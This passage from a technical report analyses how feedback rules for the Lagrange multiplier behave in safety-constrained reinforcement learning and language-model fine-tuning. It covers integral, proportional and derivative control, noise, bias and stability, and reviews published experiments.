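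When the gain exceeds the limit, the swings in a real training run can't grow forever, because the multiplier hits zero at one end and often a cap at the other. A gain well below the limit can also be too high. In one Safety Gym task, Stooke and colleagues found that fast integral feedback controlled the cost but made the multiplier swing between its extremes, which lowered the final reward.

### The bias from the floor at zero

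Restoring the floor at zero stops the errors from cancelling. Suppose that the policy is safe without any penalty, with an average cost m below the limit, so the right multiplier is zero. A batch that happens to look unsafe raises λ, but a batch that happens to look very safe can't lower it below zero. The average multiplier is therefore positive.

To find its size, ignore the policy's response for the moment, so that the true violation stays at −m. The multiplier then follows a random walk with a barrier. Each step is

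s_k = K_I(n_k − m),

and when a step would take λ below zero, the floor adds just enough, u_k, to bring it back up to zero. So

λ_k + s_k = λ_{k+1} − u_k.

Either λ_{k+1} or u_k is always zero, so squaring the right-hand side leaves no cross term:

(λ_k + s_k)² = λ_{k+1}² + u_k².

In the long run, λ² has the same average at every update and cancels from the two sides. The noise in s_k is independent of λ_k, so what remains is

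average λ = [K_I²(σ² + m²) − average u²] / (2K_I m).

The pushes from the floor must balance the downward drift, so the average of u is K_I m, and the average of u² is at least K_I²m². Therefore

average λ ≤ K_I σ²/(2m).

The bound is a good approximation when m is much smaller than σ. In queueing theory, the same result bounds average waiting times, because a queue can't be shorter than zero either.

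Suppose the cost limit is 25, the average cost is 23 and σ = 8, which is close to the minimum estimated earlier for a batch of 20 race-car episodes. With K_I = 0.01, the bound is 0.01 × 64/4 = 0.16, and for bell-curve noise λ averages about 0.12. In the reference loop, each unit of λ eventually lowers the cost by 2, so the unnecessary penalty lowers it by roughly another 0.24. With K_I = 0.1, the bound is 1.6. A multiplier that large would lower the cost by more than the original margin, and the wider margin would then pull λ back down. The policy's response therefore limits the bias but sacrifices some reward.

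The bias shrinks quickly once the margin exceeds the noise. At m = σ, the average multiplier for bell-curve noise is a quarter of the bound. This fits a result from Han, who set a limit of 10% on refusals of harmless requests. After Han corrected the scorer's bias, the policy's refusal rate was well under the limit, and the multiplier on refusals ended the runs at 0.00 to 0.01.

A constraint that does need a penalty can suffer from the same bias if λ* is small enough that noise sometimes drives λ to zero. In the long run, measured costs below the limit d must offset the upward pushes from the floor. The average cost is therefore below d by the average push divided by K_I.

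### Changing the multiplier by a percentage

One way to avoid the floor is to multiply λ by a factor instead of adding to it. Early work on training language models from human preferences did this with a related penalty. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, penalised a model for drifting away from its starting point. They measured drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models give every text the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. Runs with the same penalty weight β sometimes ended with quite different amounts of drift, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, they therefore chose a target for the KL divergence and adjusted β after each batch:

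e = (KL − target)/target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1e).

Ziegler and colleagues call this a proportional controller in log space, but in this report's terms it is integral feedback, because the adjustments accumulate in the logarithm of β.

The rule relies on large batches (512 or 1,024 samples) instead of a smoothing filter, and on the clip, which limits the change in β to 2% per batch. Even if every batch is far over the target, β takes 35 updates to double.

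Clipping limits the effect of outliers, but it can bias a safety controller when costs are skewed. In the earlier example, rare disasters put the policy's true average cost exactly at the limit of 25. About 36% of its batches have a measured cost of 15, and 26% have a measured cost of 35 or more. The clip treats all of these as errors of 20%, so the low batches outweigh the high ones because they are more common. With an unchanging policy, this rule would halve the multiplier in about 345 updates. If the policy responded to the falling multiplier, its average cost would drift above the limit.

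Reports on the adaptive penalty are mixed. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), a run that started with β = 0.05 gained reward at first and then lost it. The paper attributes the loss to the model moving so far from its starting point that the penalty came to dominate the reward. Integral feedback typically reacts late like this, although the experiment doesn't show how much of the penalty's growth came from β and how much from the KL divergence itself. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, compared fixed weights instead. Human raters scored the models best at weights of around 0.01 to 0.02 and poorly at 0 and 2.

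Dai and colleagues brought the multiplicative idea to safety costs in Safe RLHF. Their rule is

ln λ_{k+1} = ln λ_k + αλ_k × (violation),

where α is a learning rate and the violation is their moving-average estimate. For a small step, this is nearly the same as

λ_{k+1} = λ_k + αλ_k² × (violation).

The effective gain K_I is therefore αλ², which changes during training. Dai and colleagues trained in three rounds, with α set to 0.01, 0.04 and 0.04 and λ starting at 1, 0.5 and 1, so the effective gain started at 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04.

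While λ is small, both noise and real violations have little effect on it. Suppose that a long safe period has reduced λ to 0.1 and the cost then rises to 1 above the limit and stays there. With α = 0.04, λ takes about 225 updates to get back to 1, then only 13 more to reach 2. An additive rule with K_I = 0.04 would need 23 and 25 updates, respectively.

Safe RLHF's good results are stronger evidence for adjusting the weight than for this particular way of adjusting it. Dai and colleagues compared their adaptive multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very small and very large weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and even the middle weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adaptive multiplier in GPT-4's evaluations. Over the three rounds, the share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Each round also brought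 new preference data and retrained reward and cost models, so the drop can't be attributed to the multiplier alone.

### Multipliers in recent training

The additive rule with a floor is now the usual choice. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes it as the standard method for constrained training from human feedback. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives the same kind of update from game theory. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies the rule to models that control robots, moving the multiplier by the violation in each batch.

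The same oscillation has reappeared in language model training. *RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma et al., 2025) trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write prompts that provoke toxic answers from another model, with a constraint to keep the prompts from turning into gibberish. With the additive rule, a badly chosen learning rate caused "severe oscillation" in the multiplier and made training unstable.

Their replacement ignores the size of the violation. Let y be 1 if the measured cost is over the limit and 0 otherwise. At each update, the rule takes a step that reduces

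−y ln λ − (1 − y) ln(1 − λ).

Zheng and colleagues report a steadier multiplier and fewer gibberish prompts, probably because the rule no longer keeps a running sum. The expression is smallest on average when λ equals the share of batches over the limit. If the task needs λ = 0.7, then 70% of batches must measure over the limit, and for bell-curve noise the average cost must stay about half of σ above it. Ordinary integral feedback would hold λ at 0.7 with the average cost at the limit.

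Han's method for vision-language models keeps the sum, adding 0.5 times the smoothed violation to λ at each step and confining λ to between 0 and 10. The runs last only 80 steps, so the multiplier has little time to build up. In the run described earlier, the refusal multiplier reached 2.8, which roughly matches a simple estimate. The scorer's average of 0.18 was 0.08 above the limit, and 80 steps of 0.5 × 0.08 add up to 3.2.

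Han proves that, leaving noise aside, if the multiplier settles between its floor and its cap, the true rate equals the limit minus the scorer's bias. In that run, this would be a refusal rate of −6%, which is impossible, so the multiplier would have kept climbing towards its cap. A scorer that reads too low can instead leave the multiplier at zero while the true rate is over the limit. After Han corrected the scorer with a few hundred labelled responses, harmful answers on test prompts fell to 4.8%, compared with 7.6% for the uncorrected scorer and 8.9% for standard training without a safety limit.

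Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind several of these methods, can also stop the multiplier from affecting the policy. It scores each output by its distance from the average reward for the same prompt, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. On a harmful prompt, Han's reward minus the penalty is 1 − (1 + λ)p, where p is the estimated probability of harm. Raising λ scales the distances and the standard deviation by the same factor, so the scores stay the same. This amounts to setting b to zero in the reference loop, which no choice of K_I can fix. Han's multiplier on harm climbed to between 3.2 and 4.7 without changing the policy, and 10.2% of the test answers were harmful, more than without any limit.

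One remedy, used by Girgis and colleagues, is to skip the division and instead standardise the reward and the cost separately, applying the multipliers afterwards. They also compute the weights on reward and costs from unrestricted numbers called logits, in a way that makes the weights add up to one. Adding to a cost's logit multiplies the ratio of its weight to the reward's weight, so this is still a form of multiplicative update. Separate standardisation made learning more stable in a grid world where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava and a flat battery, with a 1% limit on each kind of violation.

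## Proportional feedback: damping bought with noise

Under integral feedback, λ keeps rising until the cost is back at the limit, so the cost overshoots. Proportional feedback adds a term to λ that shrinks as soon as the violation does. This term damps the overshoot, but it multiplies the latest measurement, including its error, instead of averaging it with earlier ones.

### Where the damping comes from

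Stooke and colleagues show the braking effect by extending Platt and Barr's equations. If λ contains the term K_P g, where g is the violation, then its rate of change contains K_P g′:

λ′ = K_I g + K_P g′.

By the chain rule, g′ = ∇gᵀθ′, which measures how far the parameters' motion θ′ points in the direction of rising cost. Differentiating θ′ = −∇f − λ∇g and substituting for λ′, as before, gives

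θ″ + (A + K_P∇g∇gᵀ)θ′ + K_I g∇g = 0.

(Stooke and colleagues write β for K_P here.) The spring force is the same as before, but the friction has gained the term K_P∇g∇gᵀ. Platt and Barr's energy now changes at the rate

−θ′·Aθ′ − K_P(g′)².

The new term removes energy whenever the cost is changing, even if the objective and the constraint have no curvature. It adds no friction to motion that leaves the cost unchanged.

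Platt and Barr damped their oscillations by adding a quadratic penalty, (c/2)g², to the objective. The penalty also produces a friction term, c∇g∇gᵀ, but it adds a second term, cg∇²g, which can be negative and amplify the motion. Proportional feedback avoids the second term and changes only the rule for λ.

### Speed and noise in the reference loop

The derivation assumes that g is known exactly. To see what happens with noise, set λ_k = λ* + K_P(x_k + n_k) in the reference loop and leave out the floor at zero for now. The result is

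x_{k+1} = (1 − a′)x_k − bK_P n_k, where a′ = a + bK_P.

(The prime on a marks a new value, not a rate of change.) Proportional feedback therefore makes the policy settle at the rate a′ instead of a. In the long run the variance V of the violation is the same at every update, so V = (1 − a′)²V + b²K_P²σ², and

V = b²K_P²σ²/[a′(2 − a′)].

The multiplier has variance K_P²(V + σ²), because the newest error is independent of the current violation.

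| K_P | a′ | Updates for a violation to fall to a third | Std. dev. of violation | Std. dev. of multiplier | Lasting violation if λ* rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 7 | 0.19σ | 1.02σ | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 3 | 0.39σ | 3.2σ | 0.29 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 1 | 1.00σ | 14σ | 0.10 |

With K_P = 10, a single update removes almost all of the violation, but the true cost then varies as much as the measurement error. Higher gains overcorrect, and above K_P = 19.5 the loop is unstable. If the measured outputs are eight updates old, that limit drops to about 2.1.

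The policy responds slowly and smooths out part of the noise, so the cost is much less noisy than the multiplier. A noisy multiplier can still do harm. Suppose λ* = 1, K_P = 1 and σ = 2. An error of one standard deviation upwards raises λ to 3, and an equal error downwards lowers it to zero. With the 1 + λ scaling that Stooke and colleagues use, the weight on reward then varies between a quarter and one.

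The floor also causes a larger bias than it does under integral feedback. In the earlier example of a policy that needs no penalty (cost 2 below the limit, with σ = 8), integral feedback with K_I = 0.01 gave an average λ of about 0.12. Proportional feedback with K_P = 1 gives an average of 2.3 if the policy doesn't respond to the penalty. Once the policy does respond, the cost settles nearly 5 below the limit instead of 2.

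As the last column of the table shows, proportional feedback alone leaves a lasting violation when λ* rises. So add the running sum back, ending it at the previous measurement to match the timing of the earlier integral rule:

x_{k+1} = (2 − a′)x_k − (1 − a′ + bK_I)x_{k−1} − bK_P n_k + b(K_P − K_I)n_{k−1}.

Apart from the noise, this is the earlier equation with a′ in place of a. The stability limit on K_I therefore rises from a/b to a/b + K_P, which is from 0.5 to 1.5 when K_P = 1. The gain at which oscillation begins, a′²/(4b), rises from 0.00625 to about 0.056. The variance is

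Var(x) = σ²[(2 − a′)bK_I + b²K_P² + b²(K_P − K_I)²] / [(a′ − bK_I)(4 − 2a′ + bK_I)].

The next table applies it. The last two columns again describe a noise-free case in which λ* rises by 1. The total is the sum of the violations at all updates where the cost is over the limit.

| K_I | K_P | Std. dev. of violation | Std. dev. of multiplier | Peak violation | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
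| 0.01 | 0 | 0.10σ | 0.06σ | 1.37 | 102 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.20σ | 1.01σ | 0.61 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.35σ | 0.39σ | 0.76 | 21 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.27σ | 1.00σ | 0.47 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1.42σ | 2.87σ | 0.48 | 33 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.46σ | 1.23σ | 0.35 | 4 |

Whether damping adds noise depends on the integral gain. At K_I = 0.01 the loop is already steady without damping, so the proportional part doubles the noise in the cost. At K_I = 0.4 the undamped loop amplifies noise by oscillating. Damping then removes more noise than the proportional part adds, and even the multiplier is steadier.

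Increasing K_P damps the oscillation and removes the extra violations it causes, but it cannot bring the total violation below 1/K_I, because the violations must still add up to 1/K_I when those below the limit count as negative. Too much damping spreads that total over a long time. With K_I = 0.1, the oscillation disappears at K_P = 1.5. At K_P = 10, the peak is only 0.10, but the violation then takes about 72 updates to halve.

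### The Safety Gym experiments

Stooke and colleagues tested this combination on four Safety Gym tasks. PointGoal1 uses a simple point-like robot and has a cost limit of 25. CarButton1 uses a wheeled robot and has a limit of 50. DoggoGoal2 and DoggoButton1 use a four-legged robot with 12 joints and have limits of 50 and 200, respectively. For each task, they varied K_I from about 0.0001 to 0.1 and compared no proportional feedback with K_P = 0.25 and K_P = 1, averaging four runs per setting. They recorded the final reward and the sum of all violations during training.

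With integral feedback alone, the cost overshot or oscillated in most tasks. Raising K_I made the oscillations smaller and faster until they disappeared, but the final reward fell. (In the reference loop, a higher K_I prolongs the swings when λ reacts one update late. Their algorithm sets λ just before it updates the policy, and with that order the swings die out at the same rate whatever K_I is.)

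On DoggoGoal2, adding proportional feedback reduced most oscillations to the noise level for K_I above 0.0001, and the reward stayed fairly high for K_I below 0.1. Some settings combined a high reward with a lower total violation than any integral-only setting achieved. On all four tasks, proportional feedback lowered the total violation over a wide range of K_I, up to about 0.1. At higher values, the integral part dominated and the advantage disappeared.

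The multiplier swings described earlier, which lowered the final reward, occurred on DoggoButton1 with K_I = 0.1 and no proportional feedback. Stooke and colleagues plotted λ/(1 + λ), the share of the objective's weight that falls on cost, over the first 500 updates. When this share is near 1, the policy learns almost nothing from reward. With K_I = 0.001 plus proportional feedback, the share was fairly steady, so the policy could learn from reward at every update. The cost oscillations mostly disappeared with both settings.

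These results are good evidence for damping but provide little evidence about raw proportional feedback, because the controller smoothed the proportional signal with a running average that kept 95% of its old value at each update. The signal needed smoothing because each update collected 13,312 steps and episodes last 1,000, so only about 13 episodes ended per update. The total violation is also estimated from training data. It counts only amounts above the limit, so for a policy exactly at the limit, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ adds about 0.4σ per update. This affects every controller that keeps the cost near the limit and makes the differences between them harder to see.

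### Momentum as negative damping

Many optimisers use momentum, in which each step includes a fraction of the previous one. It often speeds up ordinary training, so it might seem a natural way to make λ respond faster. Sohrabi and colleagues show that it does the opposite of damping. Their rule, νPI, is

λ_{k+1} = λ_k + K_I e_k + K_P(s_k − s_{k−1}),

where e_k is the measured violation and s_k is a running average of it that keeps a fraction ν of its old value. With ν = 0 there is no smoothing, and the rule is ordinary proportional and integral feedback.

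Suppose K_I = K_P = 1, ν = 0, and the violation falls from 10 to 4. The integral part adds 4 to the multiplier λ and the proportional part subtracts 6, so λ falls by 2 even though the cost is still over the limit. If the violation instead rises from 4 to 10, λ goes up by 16, compared with 10 under integral feedback alone.

Now consider momentum with step size α and momentum fraction β. Sohrabi and colleagues prove that it is the same as νPI with

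ν = β, K_I = α/(1 − β) and K_P = −αβ/(1 − β)².

For positive β, the proportional gain is negative, so the multiplier rises more than under integral feedback alone while the violation is shrinking, and less while it is growing. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.9, for example, K_I is 0.1 and K_P is −0.9. Under integral feedback alone, the reference loop would be stable at K_I = 0.1, well below the limit of 0.5. This much momentum lowers the limit to about 0.07, so the loop is unstable.

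Negative momentum gives a positive K_P, and other researchers had already found it helpful in problems of this kind. But it ties the three settings together, while νPI lets a designer choose them separately.

Sohrabi and colleagues tested the damping on a constraint without measurement noise. They trained an image classifier and limited its density, the share of parameters that remain active, which the software can calculate exactly from the model. With a limit of 50%, integral feedback alone overshot and left the final density 17 percentage points below the limit. The gap shrank to 13.8 points with K_P = 0.8 and 3.3 points with K_P = 4. With K_P = 9.6, the density ended 0.2 points above the limit, and training accuracy rose from 97.0% to 98.0%. Accuracy on new images hardly changed. Too large a K_P left the density over the limit at the end of training.

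### Exact measurements that still fluctuate

Proportional feedback went wrong in one of the same paper's experiments. The task was to classify people in a census dataset while giving all ten combinations of sex and race the same rate of positive predictions. Each combination had its own constraint and multiplier. Without constraints, the largest gap between a group's rate and the overall rate was 20 percentage points.

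A search over gains gave K_P = 5 and K_I = 0.03. Without smoothing, the multipliers were noisy and training was unstable, and larger values of K_P made this worse. With smoothing at ν = 0.99, the gap shrank faster than under integral feedback alone, and training accuracy was 92.4% compared with 89%. The final gap was about 1.7 points in every case.

Sohrabi and colleagues explain the instability as amplified constraint noise. However, they updated the multipliers only once per epoch (one pass through the training data) and measured the constraints on all 30,162 training examples. The measured gaps were therefore the true gaps on that dataset, with no sampling error in the sense of n_k. The fluctuations came from the model, which took about 59 optimiser steps per epoch, each based on a random batch of 512 examples. A group that makes up 0.3% of the data would appear in a batch only once or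 twice, so individual steps can easily move its rate in the wrong direction.

Proportional feedback can reduce real fluctuations in the violation. If a random disturbance with standard deviation σ_w changes the violation itself at every update of the reference loop, the violation varies by 3.2σ_w without feedback and by 1.9σ_w with K_P = 1. Feedback helps because part of each disturbance remains when the correction takes effect.

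Two things could have spoiled this in the fairness experiment. First, a gap that comes from the last few batches of an epoch may disappear during the next epoch without any correction. An exact measurement of such a gap predicts later gaps no better than a noisy one, and the controller amplifies it in the same way. Second, the model has 59 steps to respond to each new multiplier, so b may be large and K_P = 5 may overcorrect. Heavy smoothing would help in either case, so its success doesn't show which explanation is right.

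Smoothing can also hurt convergence. In another test by Sohrabi and colleagues, on a noise-free classification problem, νPI converged for many gains with ν = 0 but for none with ν = 0.9.

### The augmented Lagrangian in disguise

Proportional feedback turns out to be closely related to a much older method. The augmented Lagrangian method, which dates from 1969, gives the optimiser both a multiplier and a quadratic penalty. For a constraint that requires g to be exactly zero, the quantity to minimise is

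f + μg + (c/2)g²,

where μ is the multiplier and c the strength of the penalty. Its gradient is

∇f + (μ + cg)∇g.

A gradient step therefore uses μ + cg as the multiplier. If μ is a running sum of violations, as in the usual version of the method, then μ is the integral part and cg is a proportional part with K_P = c.

Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025) show in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* that, for equality constraints, the two methods produce exactly the same sequence of models if K_P and c are equal and constant, the starting multipliers match, and the model takes one step per multiplier update. This holds for any optimiser that uses only gradients, including Adam.

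The equivalence is weaker for safety limits because they are inequalities. The augmented method applies the floor at zero twice per update, once to μ and once to μ + cg, while the feedback rule applies it only once, so the two can follow different paths. Under standard conditions, they still converge to the same solutions from nearby starting points.

This gives proportional feedback a guarantee that the plain multiplier rule lacks. In non-convex problems, which include nearly all neural network training, the plain rule may be unable to settle at some valid solutions. With a large enough K_P and small enough steps, the combined rule converges to any well-behaved local solution if it starts close enough. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien also prove that oscillations near the solution disappear above some finite value of K_P. That value depends on the solution, so designers still have to find it by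 trial, perhaps with the schedules that users of the augmented method developed for raising c during training.

A very large K_P also makes the optimization ill-conditioned. The penalty adds curvature of c|∇g|², but only in the direction that changes the cost. Suppose this curvature is 100 and is 1 in all other directions. Gradient descent is stable only if its step size is below about 0.02, so each step covers at most 2% of the remaining distance in the other directions. The cost stays close to its limit while the reward improves very slowly.

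The guarantee doesn't carry over directly to the Safety Gym experiments, where Stooke and colleagues make eight passes over each batch before updating λ again. If the model takes several steps per multiplier update, μ + cg goes out of date after the first step, and the equivalence fails. Second-order optimisers, which use curvature as well as gradients, also break the equivalence. In both cases, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend using the augmented Lagrangian itself. Their proofs also treat the constraint and its gradient as exact, so they don't quantify the effect of noise. In a noisy system, the penalty's cg would contain the same measurement error as the proportional part.

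### Independent tests

Later comparisons by other groups are less favourable. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) compared the ordinary integral rule with a proportional-integral controller on four navigation tasks, using six random seeds and a cost limit of 25. It reports each rule's best reward within the limit and how often the cost exceeded the limit after first reaching it.

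| Task | Best reward, integral | Best reward, both parts | Time over limit, integral | Time over limit, both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle1 | 46.99 | 47.82 | 44.7% | 17.3% |
| Goal1 | 18.76 | never reached limit | 47.3% | never reached limit |
| Button1 | 5.23 | 4.17 | 24.4% | 26.6% |
| Push1 | 3.04 | 3.63 | 20.8% | 2.2% |

The controller with both parts gave a steadier multiplier on every task, but it clearly reduced violations on only two. Spoor and colleagues conclude that the method needs careful tuning.

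The settings make this a weak test of damping, however. The integral rule had a gain of 0.035, while the other controller had K_I = K_P = 0.0001, so its integral part was 350 times slower. If the average cost is 50, twice the limit, its proportional part is 0.0025, which is far too small to damp λ noticeably. Its integral part grows by the same amount per update and needs 400 updates, or 8 million simulation steps, to add 1 to λ. One would expect both the steadier multiplier and the failure on Goal1 from a very slow integral controller. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one configuration.

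They also smoothed the proportional signal, again keeping 95% of the old average. OmniSafe, the toolkit they used, includes this smoothing as a controller setting. So neither their results nor those of Stooke and colleagues show how an unsmoothed proportional part performs in reinforcement learning.

*Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a different approach to safe training, compared PID control using stronger gains with the ordinary multiplier rule and found no significant difference, even after considerable tuning. On a task with a simulated car, with K_I = 0.01 and K_P = 0.1, the average cost during training was 13.7 under PID control and 16.7 under the ordinary rule, and the average reward was the same. However, the 99th percentile of episode cost was higher under PID control, at 83 compared with 64. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* also reports that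 PID multipliers still oscillate and depend heavily on their settings.

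## Derivative feedback: predicting from differences

Derivative feedback responds to how fast the cost is climbing, so it can raise λ while the cost is still below its limit. Integral and proportional feedback depend on how far the cost is from the limit, and add nothing to λ until the cost exceeds it.

Combined with the proportional part, it amounts to a forecast. While the cost is rising, the two parts add up to

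K_P Δ_k + K_D D_k = K_P(Δ_k + hD_k), where h = K_D/K_P.

The bracket is the violation h updates from now if the cost keeps rising at its latest rate. Suppose the limit is 25, the measured cost has just risen from 18 to 20, K_P = 0.05 and K_D = 0.25. Then h is 5, and the forecast cost is 20 + 5 × 2 = 30. The proportional and derivative parts together contribute 0.05 × (30 − 25) = 0.25 to the multiplier, although the cost is still 5 below the limit. Without the derivative part, the contribution would be −0.25.

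### Extra mass rather than friction

Stooke and colleagues work out what this does to Platt and Barr's equations. With g as the violation, the derivative part adds K_D g″ to the rate of change of λ:

λ′ = K_I g + K_D g″.

The second derivative g″ contains the acceleration of the parameters, θ″. Collecting the acceleration terms on one side gives

θ″ + B⁻¹Aθ′ + (K_I g + K_D θ′ᵀ∇²g θ′)B⁻¹∇g = 0, where B = 1 + K_D∇g∇gᵀ

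and 1 stands for the identity matrix. In the picture of a weight on a spring, B makes the weight heavier, but only for motion that changes the cost. A heavier weight is harder to set moving, so the cost rises more slowly. It is also harder to stop, because the friction A hasn't grown.

The equation also has a new force, K_D θ′ᵀ∇²g θ′, which grows with the square of the speed. It pushes the cost down when the cost curves upwards along the path of training, and up when it curves downwards. Stooke and colleagues conclude that the derivative method "acts predictively, but may be prone to instability".

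The reference loop has no curvature, so it shows the effect of the mass alone. As in the earlier tables, K_I = 0.1 and λ* rises by 1. Measurements are exact, and the derivative part reacts to falls as well as rises. The peak violation drops from 0.76 without derivative feedback to 0.73 with K_D = 1 and 0.64 with K_D = 5, but the time the swings take to halve grows from 34 updates to 37 and 48. Proportional feedback with K_P = 1 cut the peak much further, to 0.47.

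*SPPID* (Centorrino, Hoteit and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect geometrically. The derivative part slows the parameters' movement by a factor of 1 + K_D|∇g|² in the direction that changes the cost and doesn't affect movement in other directions. As K_D goes to infinity, the parameters can only move along surfaces of constant cost. Derivative feedback therefore resists changes in the cost whether or not the cost is near the limit, and the integral part has to move it to the right level.

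Centorrino and colleagues prove that training with all three parts converges under standard conditions, assuming continuous time and exact measurements. They use all three parts only for equality constraints and leave out the derivative part for inequality constraints, which include safety limits. Sohrabi and colleagues also leave the derivative part out of νPI.

### Noise in a difference

A real controller has to estimate the rate of change from measurements. The simplest estimate is the latest measurement minus the one before:

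m_k − m_{k−1} = (x_k − x_{k−1}) + (n_k − n_{k−1}).

The two errors are independent, so their variances add even though the controller subtracts one cost from the other. The difference has variance 2σ² and standard deviation of about 1.41σ. The levels of the two costs mostly cancel, so a steady trend contributes only its change over one update.

Suppose the true cost climbs from 0 to the limit of 25 over 100 updates, with σ = 2. Each update adds 0.25 to the cost, but the difference between consecutive measurements has a noise standard deviation of 2.83, eleven times as much. The measured cost therefore falls on about 46% of updates. Extrapolating increases the error further. A forecast h updates ahead has a standard deviation of σ√((1 + h)² + h²), which is 7.8σ for the five-update forecast above.

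Engineers describe the same problem by frequency. If a signal oscillates at ω radians per update, taking differences multiplies the size of the oscillation by

2|sin(ω/2)|.

Differencing shrinks an oscillation with a period of 100 updates to 6% of its size, leaves one with a period of six updates the same size, and doubles one that alternates up and down at every update. Real changes in a slowly adjusting policy are mostly slow, while independent sampling errors contain all frequencies equally. Differencing therefore suppresses most of the real change and amplifies the fastest part of the sampling error.

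The doubling also sets a stability limit. With proportional feedback alone, the reference loop became unstable above K_P = 19.5, when the cost started to overcorrect at every update. With derivative feedback alone, such an alternation enters the controller at twice its size, so the limit on K_D is half the limit on K_P, or 9.75.

The policy filters out much of the noise. An error in one measurement raises the multiplier at that update and lowers it by the same amount at the next, and a slow policy barely has time to react in between. With K_D = 1, the standard deviation of the reference loop's multiplier is about 1.4σ, but that of the true cost is only 0.10σ, compared with 0.19σ under proportional feedback with K_P = 1. The bigger problem is that the multiplier jumps around, which changes the weight on reward from update to update. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a benchmark for safe reinforcement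 learning, similarly warns that too large a K_D makes the multiplier excessively sensitive to noise and can cause oscillations.

### The bias from keeping only increases

This cancellation happens only if the derivative term responds equally to rises and falls. The rule of Stooke and colleagues responds only to rises, so an error that makes one measurement too high still raises λ, but the apparent fall that follows does not lower it.

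The average effect is easy to work out. Suppose there is no trend, so the difference is pure noise and is as likely to be positive as negative. Keeping only the positive values then leaves half the average absolute difference. For bell-curve noise with standard deviation s, the average absolute value is s√(2/π), and here s is √2σ. The derivative part therefore adds, on average,

K_D × ½ × √2σ × √(2/π) = K_D σ/√π ≈ 0.56 K_D σ.

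With K_D = 1 and σ = 2, this permanently raises the multiplier by 1.13 while the true cost stays constant. The result doesn't depend much on the noise following a bell curve. In the earlier example of 20 episodes with rare disasters, where σ was 9.7, the average false rise is 5.1 cost points, compared with 5.5 for bell-curve noise of the same size.

Noise also halves the response to a small trend, because the rule discards about half of the differences. The errors no longer cancel, so more noise reaches the true cost, about 0.17σ rather than 0.10σ in the reference loop with K_D = 1.

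The integral part can compensate for the bias by settling at a lower value, as long as λ* is at least as large as the bias. If λ* is 3, the running sum needs to supply only 1.87. If λ* is 0.5, the sum falls to zero and the multiplier still averages about 1.13. The cost then settles roughly 1.3 below the limit, and the policy earns less reward than the limit allows.

The compensation also takes time. If a designer cuts the batch to a quarter of its size halfway through training, σ doubles and the average multiplier immediately rises by another 1.13, although the policy is no less safe than before. At K_I = 0.01, the running sum cancels this increase only after measurements have fallen below the limit by a total of 113 cost points.

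*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) uses the same one-sided difference in one of its methods, with no smoothing in the formula. That method's controller compares predicted costs, so the size of the bias depends on how much the prediction errors vary from one update to the next.

### Comparing averages 15 updates apart

In their experiments, Stooke and colleagues smoothed the cost with a running average that keeps ρ = 0.9 of its old value at each update, then took the difference between the current average and the one from 15 updates before. The OmniSafe toolkit implements the same scheme with adjustable settings.

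Each of these averages has a standard deviation of 0.23σ. The two share some old measurements, so their errors have a correlation of 0.9¹⁵ = 0.21, and the standard deviation of the difference is

0.23σ × √(2 × (1 − 0.21)) = 0.29σ.

A steady trend moves both averages at the same speed, so their difference contains 15 updates' worth of the trend. The ratio of trend to noise is about 73 times higher than for a raw difference. The cost that climbed by 0.25 per update now produces a difference of 3.75 with noise of 0.58, which is easy to detect.

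| | Last two measurements | Averages 15 updates apart |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a trend of 1 per update | 1 | 15 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 1.41σ | 0.29σ |
| Average of the one-sided rule without a trend | 0.56σ | 0.12σ |
| Average age of the estimated trend | 0.5 updates | 16.5 updates |

The drawback is delay, shown in the last row. The running average trails the cost by 9 updates, and the midpoint of a 15-update interval is another 7.5 updates back. The estimate therefore describes the trend 16 updates earlier than a raw difference would. When a steady climb begins, the signal takes about 15 updates to reach half its final strength and 30 to reach 90%. It fades just as slowly when the climb ends, so the controller keeps penalising the rise after it has stopped.

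This matters when the cost climbs quickly. A cost that takes 100 updates to reach the limit leaves plenty of time to respond, but if it takes ten, the signal is at only 28% of its final strength by then.

The delay also changes how derivative feedback acts. In an oscillation, a raw difference peaks a quarter of a cycle before the cost, when the cost is rising fastest. If the cost oscillates with a period of about 57 updates, the smoothing and the delay cancel that lead. A difference that counts both rises and falls then peaks with the cost and acts like proportional feedback with K_P about equal to K_D, adding friction instead of mass.

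The reference loop with K_I = 0.1 is close to this case because it completes a cycle in about 63 updates. When λ* rises by 1, the delayed difference with K_D = 1 holds the peak violation to 0.61, compared with 0.73 for the raw difference. So the delayed difference can control the cost better, though mainly by comparing the present with the recent past and less by predicting. The same settings would act differently in a faster or slower loop. For example, an oscillation with a period of exactly 15 updates would vanish from the signal.

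### A false rise at the start of training

The first update has no earlier cost to compare with. The published algorithm of Stooke and colleagues sets the previous cost to zero, so the controller treats the whole first measurement as a sudden rise. Suppose a policy starts with a steady cost of 20 under a limit of 25, and K_P and K_D are both 0.05. The proportional term contributes −0.25 and the derivative term +1.00, so λ starts at 0.75 when it should be zero.

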